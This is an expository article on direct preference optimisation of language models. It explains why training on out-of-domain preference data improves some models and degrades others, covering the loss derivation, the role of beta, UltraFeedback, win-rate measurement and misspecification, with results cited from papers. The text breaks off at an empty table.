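# Direct preference optimisation on out-of-domain prompts: why it improves some language models and degrades others

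## How DPO works and what makes a prompt out of domain

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair marked. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate scoring model to the comparisons and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO needs no scoring model and no sampling of answers during training. Developers of open models began using it in late 2023, and many still use it as one of several training stages. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among recent models trained with it, and says it can produce a solid model but not the best one.

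Collecting comparisons is expensive, so teams often download a public set. Its prompts come from other people's users or from older datasets, and the same set can help one model and harm another. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B the same preliminary training and then applied DPO to both with identical settings. One of their preference sets contained only programming problems, and training on it raised both models' scores on HumanEval, a coding test, by about twelve points. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, Llama's score fell from 54.95 to 45.05, while Qwen's rose slightly from 59.22 to 59.56.

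General-purpose data can also affect the two models differently. After DPO on UltraFeedback, a broad public dataset, Qwen's score on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as word limits, rose from 68.06 to 75.74, while Llama's fell from 72.45 to 71.59. Llama's drop is small enough to be noise, but its failure to gain about seven points as Qwen did is harder to explain that way.

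### From preference pairs to a loss

A language model begins as a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Developers usually then train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before they apply DPO. The *starting model* is the model as it stands when DPO begins. Many papers call it the "base model", but others reserve that term for the pretrained model.

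Write $x$ for a prompt and $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model writes the answer $y$ to it. A preference pair is a prompt with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. To learn from such pairs, DPO needs an assumption about how the marks arise, and it borrows one from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. Every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge picks one answer over another depends on the difference between their rewards:

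$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, the judge picks each half the time. If one answer's reward is one point higher, the judge picks it 73% of the time, and if it is three points higher, 95% of the time. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation below depends on that.

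Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that RLHF already used. The model should earn a high reward without moving far from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. For each prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers that the model writes. It is zero when the model and the reference model assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised.

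This problem has an exact solution. Give each answer a weight $w(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Move the penalty inside the average, divide by $-\beta$, and the task for each prompt becomes to minimise

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{w(x,y)}$$

If the weights were a probability distribution, this would be a KL divergence, whose minimum is zero and occurs when $\pi$ equals $w$. The weights do not sum to one over all answers, so they need a normalising constant, $Z(x) = \sum_y w(x,y)$. Putting that in adds only a term $-\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$, and the best model is therefore

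$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{w(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

In words: take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and rescale. Nobody can compute this directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

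The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and every answer has an *implicit reward*: $\beta$ times the log of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference, or

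$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one is the pair's margin, $m$. Ask for the parameters that make the recorded marks most probable, and the result is the DPO loss, an average over the $N$ preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(m_i), \qquad m_i = \hat r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \hat r(x_i,y_{l,i})$$

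DPO averages its loss over only the prompts in the preference data, whereas PPO, the most common reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, can also train on unlabelled prompts.

Before the first update, the trained model and the reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on a preference pair is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5. The chosen answer is then $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as before. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the margin is $0.1\times(5+5) = 1$ and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(1) = 0.313$. The loss depends only on the margin, so it would be the same if the chosen answer had lost 5 nats and the rejected one 15.

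The size of the next update changes too. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

so each step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, with a weight that was 0.5 at the start and is 0.27 once the margin reaches 1. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little. Pairs that it gets wrong contribute most, and that includes pairs whose marks are themselves mistaken.

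### The reference model and beta

DPO's implicit reward measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began, using the reference model as the baseline. An answer can therefore earn a high reward while still being improbable. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared this reward with the model's plain probabilities. After DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit reward of a model built on Mistral 7B ranked the better answer first in 71.8% of held-out pairs. The model's plain probabilities did so in only 49.5%, no better than chance.

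A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model. At 0.01, the ten-nat swing in the example above would produce a margin of only 0.1 and leave the loss at 0.644, so training would keep increasing the swing. Liu and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback at several values of $\beta$ and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares their answers with GPT-4's. The Mistral model scored 7.57 before DPO, 14.03 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 16.25, its best, at 0.01. Tulu 2 started at 8.50 and peaked at 10.46 with $\beta = 0.02$, but at 0.01 it scored 7.86, slightly below its starting score, and at 0.005 it degenerated. A report that a dataset harmed a model is therefore hard to interpret without the value of $\beta$.

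### Three sets of prompts

A prompt is out of domain only relative to some other set of prompts, and papers do not always name both sets. Three sets matter here. The *source prompts* are those in the preference data. The *target prompts* are those the team wants the model to do well on. The *earlier prompts* are those the starting model had already learned from, in SFT or in a previous round of preference training. In the experiment by Djuhera and colleagues, the source prompts were programming problems, the target prompts for the imagined science tutor were school science questions, and the earlier prompts were those of TuluSFT, a broad instruction set.

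Source prompts can resemble the target prompts but not the starting model's earlier training data, or the reverse. Suppose a hospital collects preference pairs on discharge notes for a model that will write discharge notes. The source prompts match the target prompts, but the model's earlier training may not have included any discharge notes. If the hospital used a public chat dataset instead, the source prompts might resemble the model's earlier training data but differ from the prompts it will receive at the hospital.

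The difference between two sets, their *domain gap*, may lie in topic, format, style or the standard of quality. It helps to split a preference dataset into the steps that produce it. Someone draws a prompt, then two answers to that prompt, and then a judge gives a verdict:

$$p(x)\;\times\; p(y_1,y_2\mid x)\;\times\; p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

Any of these factors can change while the other two stay put.

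Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, built a controlled case for each of the first two. For *prompt shift*, a change in the distribution of prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, keeping the task and the human labellers the same. For *response shift*, a change in the distribution of answers to the same prompts, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback's validation set and had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers, which GPT-4 then compared under the dataset's original protocol.

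Preference labels can also change while the prompts and answers stay the same. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety dataset of the same name, for which annotators compared each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to get into somebody else's email account, a detailed answer may win the first comparison and a refusal the second. DPO on the helpfulness labels would then push the model in the opposite direction to DPO on the harmlessness labels.

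Response shift takes a special form in DPO because the model itself can supply the answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines *on-policy* answers as those from the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it. *Off-policy* answers come from people or other models. Rafailov and colleagues sample two answers from the reference model for every prompt, collect preferences between them, and train on those preferences, so the answers are on-policy at the start of training. A team that reuses a public dataset departs from this recipe, since the answers come from models it may never have used. For cases where the model that produced the answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues proposed a partial fix. They fine-tune the starting model on the chosen answers first, so that the reference model at least assigns them reasonable probability.

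A downloaded dataset therefore tends to contain both foreign prompts and foreign answers, and either could cause a bad result. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the answers by keeping the prompts and the labelling model the same and varying only whether the answers came from the public dataset or from the model in training.

### UltraFeedback

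Most of the experiments on this question use UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 63,967 prompts from six existing collections. Of these, 20,000 come from ShareGPT, a store of conversations that users had with ChatGPT, and 10,000 each come from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, two sets of model-written instructions. The rest are the training prompts of TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and FalseQA, which tests for false premises, along with prompts from FLAN, a large collection of conventional language tasks. Djuhera and colleagues later sorted the prompts by type and found that 49% were requests for information.

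For each prompt, Cui and colleagues picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, so that the answers would differ in quality as well as style. GPT-4 then graded the four answers together, scoring each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

This process gives each prompt four graded answers, but DPO needs pairs, so whoever uses the dataset has to choose them. Liu and colleagues used a ready-made version with one chosen and one rejected answer for each prompt. Sun and colleagues kept the answers but judged them with PairRM, a small model trained to compare texts, instead of GPT-4. Two papers that both report "DPO on UltraFeedback" may therefore describe models trained on different preference labels. The labels are also noisy. Djuhera and colleagues checked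 the pairs in UltraFeedback and three other public datasets with an independent reward model, whose scores matched the recorded order in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's own errors, but DPO treats every label as correct.

The 17 models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers all date from 2023 or earlier, so the answers are off-policy for any newer model. The prompts, however, can be familiar to a newer model. Liu and colleagues' Mistral model had already gone through SFT on UltraChat, one of UltraFeedback's sources, so it had seen a good part of the data's domain before. Researchers still use the dataset. *Ultra-DPO* (November 2026) trains Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback and evaluates it on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-5.2 as a judge.

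### Win rates

Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so most of these experiments report a *win rate*, the percentage of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the model's answer to a fixed comparison answer. AlpacaEval is the most common version. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a set of 805 instructions typical of what users typed into an early chatbot demonstration. GPT-4 Turbo writes the comparison answers and also acts as judge, giving the probability that the other model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, and a model compared with itself scores exactly 50%.

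Judges favour long answers. One version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. This *length-controlled win rate* varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two instructions. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Length still had some effect in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), where changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled score between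 23% and 29%.

Whether a model seems to have improved can depend on the measure. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback's off-policy answers, its raw win rate fell from 24.47% to 22.85%, but its length-controlled win rate rose from 24.59% to 27.73%. The model's answers had become about a sixth shorter.

Win rates from different papers are not directly comparable when the models are judged against different answers. Winning a quarter of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo does not show the same ability as winning a quarter against Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. AlpacaEval's target prompts are 805 general chat requests of a kind also found in UltraFeedback, so a higher win rate on them is weak evidence about a model meant for tax law.

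### Degradation and the source-target difference

Terms like "generalisation failure" can refer to either of two quantities. *Degradation* is the drop in a model's score on target prompts from before DPO to after, so measuring it requires both scores. The *source-target difference* is a model's score on source prompts minus its score on target prompts, so it can be computed from the trained model alone. Many papers emphasise only the source-target difference.

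*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports enough numbers to work out both. Its summarisation test used Reddit posts as the source and news articles as the target. Its question-answering test used a Reddit forum for engineers as the source and one for cooks as the target. The scores below are Llama-3.1-8B's win rates against human-written answers after DPO on source pairs only.

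| | Summaries: Reddit to news | Questions: engineering to cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Target score before DPO | 36.07 | 60.68 |
| Target score after DPO | 58.09 | 58.80 |
| Source score after DPO | 89.87 | 59.40 |
| Source-target difference | 31.78 | 0.60 |
| Change on target | +22.02 | −1.88 |

DPO on Reddit posts made the summarisation model much better at summarising news, although it still scores nearly 32 points lower on news than on Reddit posts, a difference that Karouzos and colleagues treat as a sign of over-specialisation. Most of that difference existed before DPO. The pretrained model scored 29 points lower on news than on Reddit, and the model DPO started from scored 23.5 points lower. For the cooking questions, the source-target difference is almost zero, but the target score went down.

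A fall of 1.88 points is small, though, and it may depend on the judge. Karouzos and colleagues suspected that their standard judge was giving credit to cooking answers written like an engineer's, so they rescored them with a judge instructed to mark down that kind of mismatch. Under the second judge, the same model's score rose from 60.24 before DPO to 60.94 after it.

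## What the DPO loss leaves undetermined on other prompts

The DPO loss depends only on the recorded pairs. If those pairs cover only engineering questions, the loss is the same whatever the model writes about cooking, and any change in the model's cooking answers is a side effect of what it learned about engineering.

A language model computes every answer from the same few billion parameters, so an update that favours one answer to one prompt also shifts the probabilities of answers to other prompts. If the model were a lookup table with a separate entry for every prompt and answer, training on one prompt would leave the others unchanged, and preference training would be useless outside its own dataset. Sharing parameters lets training improve answers to prompts outside the dataset, but it can also make them worse.

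### How an update reaches an unseen prompt

Take one small training step on a pair with prompt $x$, and ask what happens to the implicit reward of some answer $\bar y$ to an unseen prompt $\bar x$. To a first approximation the change is

$$\Delta \hat r(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\bar y\mid\bar x),\; \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\rangle$$

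where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m$ the pair's margin. The angle brackets compare two directions in parameter space: the one that would make $\bar y$ more probable, and the one that favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. If the two directions are similar, $\bar y$ gains. If they are opposed, it loses, even though it appears nowhere in the data.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) works out this comparison token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one, for the simplified case in which only the model's last layer is trained. Every token of the unseen answer interacts with every token of the training answers. The size of each interaction depends on how similar the model's internal representations are at the two positions. Its sign depends partly on the tokens themselves, because identical tokens pull in the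 same direction while different tokens can pull in opposite directions. Raising the probability of a chosen answer can therefore lower the probability of a paraphrase.

Razin and colleagues then tested this with prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers expressing agreement, marked as chosen, and four expressing disagreement, marked as rejected, and trained four small models on them. On prompts held out of training, the implicit reward ranked the original answers correctly every time. When the researchers reworded the answers, its accuracy fell to about 2% on both training and new prompts, so it almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

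In this experiment, changing the prompts did no damage, but changing the wording of the answers reversed the result. With only eight fixed answers, the models could satisfy the loss by favouring particular words, which is much harder with tens of thousands of different answers. The experiment is still relevant to domain gaps, because a new topic usually brings new vocabulary. Answers about braising, for example, share few words with answers about bearings, so moving from one topic to the other changes the responses as well as the prompts.

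### Sampled answers and unlabelled prompts

With PPO, less of the language model's behaviour on other prompts is a side effect of training on labelled ones, because PPO can also train on prompts that have no preference labels. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. A team with a thousand unlabelled legal questions can include them in these batches.

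PPO also applies its KL penalty to the answers the model has just written. Suppose training has made an answer to a legal question $e^{10}$ times as probable as under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, PPO subtracts $0.1\times 10 = 1$ point from that answer's reward. If the reward model gives every answer to a legal question the same score, the penalty is the only signal left, and it pulls the model back towards the reference. In DPO, $\beta$ only multiplies the log-ratios of recorded answers, and no term in the loss measures how far the model has moved on other prompts, or on unrecorded answers to the same prompts.

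*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) tests a method called HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss and adds the missing penalty, a KL penalty on answers sampled from the model during training. On Reddit summaries, a model with 2.8 billion parameters won 50.5% of comparisons after HyPO and 44.4% after DPO, and its KL divergence from the reference model was 49 instead of 69. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback, DPO raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.4% but lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75. HyPO reached 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.09 on MT-Bench. HyPO draws its prompts from the preference dataset, so these gains come from controlling unrecorded answers to source prompts. The penalty needs no labels, so it could also be applied to target prompts, which would test the idea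 here more directly.

PPO's own weakness on new prompts is its reward model. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) points out that a reward model trained on narrow data may give high scores to unfamiliar answers, and PPO will then push the language model towards them. Adding unlabelled target prompts therefore helps only to the extent that the reward model scores answers to them accurately.

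### The three-answer counterexample

Xu and colleagues illustrate what the DPO loss leaves undetermined with an example small enough to check by hand. It has one prompt with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. The dataset contains a single pair, in which answer 1 is preferred to answer 2.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
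|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Call the trained model's probabilities for the first two answers $a$ and $b$. The reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so the DPO loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. A model that always writes answer 1 therefore minimises it, as does one that writes answer 3 nine times in ten and answer 1 otherwise. A later survey, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), restates the example for a whole family of solutions. PPO can reach only the solution that gives answer 3 zero probability, because the best policy under its objective multiplies each reference probability by a factor, and answer 3 has a reference probability of zero. Xu and colleagues prove more generally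 that every solution PPO can reach with a learned reward also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some minimisers of that loss.

Unlike the model in this example, real language models give every answer some probability, however small, so the zero in the top row never occurs. This doesn't prevent the problem. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, assume a reference model with no zeros, a dataset in which no answer appears in two pairs, and a separate parameter for each answer. Then the loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected answers' probabilities go to zero and the chosen answers' probabilities stay above zero. Nearly all the probability can still end up on answers outside the dataset. A larger $\beta$ slows the approach but doesn't change the limit, because a bigger margin always lowers the loss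 when a pair has a single, unopposed verdict.

Song and colleagues object to a different feature of the example. Its preference is certain, which implies an infinite difference in reward, and its construction lets the learned reward be wrong by any amount. They build a stricter case in which the implicit reward is nearly right on every answer that the reference model can write. This case starts from the ideal policy and subtracts 0.1 from the implicit rewards of both recorded answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, each answer's probability is multiplied by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and the remaining 63% can go to the third answer. The margin between the recorded answers is unchanged, so the DPO loss is also unchanged, but the KL divergence from the reference model becomes infinite.

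These results show which solutions exist but do not establish which one training finds. A real run starts at the reference model, takes a limited number of small steps and usually stops well short of the minimum. Xu and colleagues ran a small test using neural networks, with eight prompts, eight answers and a dataset that covered only some of the prompt-answer pairs. PPO kept uncovered answers improbable, while DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23, which is the predicted kind of error but much smaller than 0.9.

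A shift towards unseen answers is not always a mistake. In an example from Song and colleagues, the model represents answer 2 as lying halfway between answers 1 and 3. If the data record a preference for answer 2 over answer 1, the model can fit it only by moving along that line towards answer 3, which gains the most probability. If all three answers start at one third, a shift of one unit gives them probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 respectively. Answers 1 and 2 both lose probability, but if answer 3 is in fact the best, DPO has made the best answer more likely even though nobody compared it with the others. Such extrapolation helps when the features that the model shares between answers match what people prefer.

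Song and colleagues also prove that DPO comes close to the best policy if its implicit reward is accurate on average and if no model it might reach gives any answer vastly more probability than the reference model does. They call the second condition global coverage. Both the condition and the guarantee cover only prompts from the training distribution, so the theorem gives no assurance about performance on prompts outside it.

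### When the model cannot represent the true reward

More data would narrow the freedom described so far, since each new pair adds a constraint. But according to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), DPO can go wrong even with unlimited, correctly labelled comparisons. The derivation of DPO assumes that the model can represent any set of answer probabilities. A real model has fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer, so there may be no setting of its parameters that corresponds to the true reward. Statisticians call an estimate made under such a false assumption misspecified.

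Let $n(x,y,y')$ be the number of times that the dataset compares answers $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$. Let $p^*$ be the true probability that a judge prefers $y$, and $p_\theta$ the probability that the model's implicit rewards imply. With enough labels, minimising the DPO loss amounts to minimising

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta\big)$$

The number of times each comparison occurs in the dataset matters only if no setting of the parameters makes every divergence zero. The model then has to be wrong somewhere, and the mix of prompts determines which errors remain after training. A given divergence adds a hundred times as much to the loss on a comparison that occurs 5,000 times as on one that occurs 50 times, and it adds nothing on prompts that never occur.

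Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three answers, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, with a third of the probability on each answer and an average reward of 1. Raising $\theta$ makes answer 1 more probable and answer 2, the best, less probable. If most of the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, fitting them requires making answer 1 more probable than answer 3, so $\theta$ goes up.

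With $\beta = 1$, 50 comparisons of answers 1 and 3, and five of each other pair, the best fit is $\theta \approx 0.40$. The probabilities become 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, and the average reward falls to 0.90. With ten comparisons of every pair, the best fit is $\theta \approx -0.43$, the probability of answer 2 rises to 0.48, and the average reward rises to 1.17. The judges' preferences are the same in both calculations, so the model improves or degrades depending only on how often each pair is compared. Coverage is as good as it could be, because the reference model gives every answer a third of the probability. The other condition in Song and colleagues' theorem, an accurate implicit reward, fails.

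It is less clear how strongly this applies to large models. Fisch and colleagues note that practical models often have far more parameters than there are training pairs, and such a model may fit every recorded pair without compromise. Gopalan and colleagues instead compare the number of parameters with the number of possible prompts and answers, which is far larger. Both comparisons are correct. The weighting by frequency probably has the most effect when something keeps the model from fitting each pair separately, such as a short training run or similar prompts with conflicting labels.

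RLHF only partly avoids this problem. Gopalan and colleagues show that, in their setting, it never lowers the average reward if the reward model has learned the true reward accurately. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) summarises theory in which both methods have errors when the true reward cannot be represented exactly. RLHF's error comes from the difference between the true reward and the best one its reward model can express, while DPO has an additional bias in the policy.

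### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the correction that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each recorded answer during training. These numbers can absorb the part of the true reward that the model cannot represent, so that part no longer distorts the model's parameters. Without restrictions, the numbers could account for all the labels and the model would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalises any combination of them that would change the direction of a small RLHF update from the starting model.

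They tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. For the in-domain test, they trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest. For the cross-domain test, they trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Before training | DPO, cross-domain | AuxDPO, cross-domain | DPO, in-domain | AuxDPO, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
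| All subjects | 25.37 | 27.06 | 39.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 |
| Engineering | 10.22 | 17.75 | 32.18 | 46.06 | 48.60 |
| Biology | 55.93 | 52.44 | 75.07 | 76.50 | 86.87 |
| History | 38.06 | 32.55 | 47.41 | 54.96 | 64.58 |
| Law | 27.25 | 23.61 | 34.50 | 42.20 | 48.01 |

A single DPO run on UltraFeedback raised the model's overall score by less than two points. Its scores rose in engineering, chemistry, business and mathematics, where they had started close to the 10% expected from guessing, but fell in biology, history, law, economics and, slightly, health.

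AuxDPO did better than DPO in every row. The advantage also appeared with Qwen3-0.6B on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model gives the better of two answers more probability. Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered the model's accuracy by 8% relative to its starting point, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. However, a DPO variant called IPO beat AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro's cross-domain ranking test with Llama-3.2-1B. The cause of AuxDPO's gains is unclear because none of these comparisons changes only how often each type of prompt occurs. The gains could come from the extra numbers acting as a general restraint on training.

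### A constructed example with one shared parameter

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. It shows how prompt frequencies and the starting model combine.

Suppose a model can give either a long answer or a short one. Before training, its log-odds of giving the long answer on target prompts are $s$, where zero means an even chance and negative values favour the short answer. DPO can change only one parameter, $w$, which is added to the log-odds on every prompt, so after training the log-odds on target prompts are $s + w$. People who write the source prompts prefer the long answer 80% of the time, while those who write the target prompts prefer it 30% of the time.

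The margin of a long answer over a short one is $\beta w$ on every prompt. DPO's best fit makes $\sigma(\beta w)$ equal to $p$, the share of training comparisons that long answers win, which gives

$$w = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the results for two starting models are as follows.

| Training prompts | Long answers win | $w$ | Log-odds on target prompts, starting at −20 | Log-odds on target prompts, starting at −5 |
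|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 80% | 13.9 | −6.1 | +8.9 |
| Even mix | 55% | 2.0 | −18.0 | −3.0 |
| Target only | 30% | −8.5 | −28.5 | −13.5 |

Both starting models almost always write short answers, which suits the target users. After training on source prompts, the model whose log-odds of a long answer started at −20 still writes one only 0.2% of the time, while the model that started at −5 writes one more than 99.9% of the time, even though the dataset, loss and learned parameter are identical. Testing the models' answers before training would hardly have distinguished them, because even log-odds of −5 mean fewer than one long answer in a hundred.

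An even mix still moves both models in the wrong direction for the target users, because the source users' preference is stronger. $w$ reaches zero only when the share of source pairs is cut to 40%. The model that started at −5 switches to mostly long answers once source pairs exceed about 65% of the data.

A higher $\beta$ helps in this example. At $\beta = 0.5$, training on source prompts gives $w = 2.8$, and the model that started at −5 still writes short answers nine times in ten. In the result of Fisch and colleagues, $\beta$ could not prevent the worst outcomes. It helps here because the labels disagree. The short answer is preferred in one comparison in five, which makes the best margin finite.

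If each model had a separate $w$ for target prompts, training on source pairs would leave that parameter at zero, and neither model would change on those prompts. Training on a mix of source and target pairs would set each parameter to suit the users for its kind of prompt. Real models fall between fully shared and fully separate parameters, and it is hard to tell in advance how much they share between two kinds of prompt.

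Length is a realistic choice for the shared parameter. Fisch and colleagues selected sets of 30,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. DPO did significantly worse when the data was skewed than their own methods, which train the language model to match a separate reward model. The methods performed similarly on unskewed data.

### How well the implicit reward ranks answers to new prompts

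One way to measure what DPO has learned about other prompts is to count how often the implicit reward ranks the chosen answer higher in labelled pairs for those prompts. This doesn't measure the quality of what the model writes. In the constructed example, both models' implicit rewards are higher for long answers after training on source prompts, so they match only 30% of the target users' choices, yet one of the models still writes short answers.

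Lin and colleagues used this measure to compare DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, a language model with an added layer that outputs a score. They trained both on the same pairs, using three starting models and three datasets: UltraFeedback, conversations from Chatbot Arena, and HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements on an assistant's helpfulness and harmlessness. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and at most 7 lower.

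Explicit reward models and DPO's implicit rewards were both less accurate out of domain, and the drop they shared was often larger than the gap between them. With Gemma-2B trained on HH-RLHF, both scored 70.8% in domain. On the other datasets, the explicit model averaged 64.1% and the implicit reward 59.7%.

Those datasets differ in prompts, answers and labellers all at once. The controlled test of prompt shift partly separates these factors by keeping the same labellers while moving from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. Here too, the implicit reward ranked the news summaries less accurately than the explicit reward model did, and it also did worse in the controlled test of response shift. Even this prompt shift changes the answers somewhat, since a news summary contains different words from a summary of a Reddit post. Lin and colleagues ran both tests only with Gemma-2B.

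To test whether a few points of reward accuracy affect the finished model, Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new training data. They first trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, which raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.88% to 10.09%. The model then generated eight answers to each prompt in a new set, and they paired the answers with the highest and lowest rewards for further DPO training. After two rounds, the win rate reached 13.86% with the explicit reward model's labels and 11.13% with the less accurate implicit reward's labels, about a quarter of the gain over 10.09%.

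The pattern has exceptions. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on Chatbot Arena conversations, the implicit reward did better than the explicit model on two of the five other datasets, by about one point each. It also averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, an earlier version of the ranking test above, compared with 56.3% for the explicit model.

A larger exception appeared in 2025, when Razin and colleagues, again including Lin, repeated the comparison with six models of one to eight billion parameters. They distinguished rewording the answers, by paraphrase or translation, from changing the domain.

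| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
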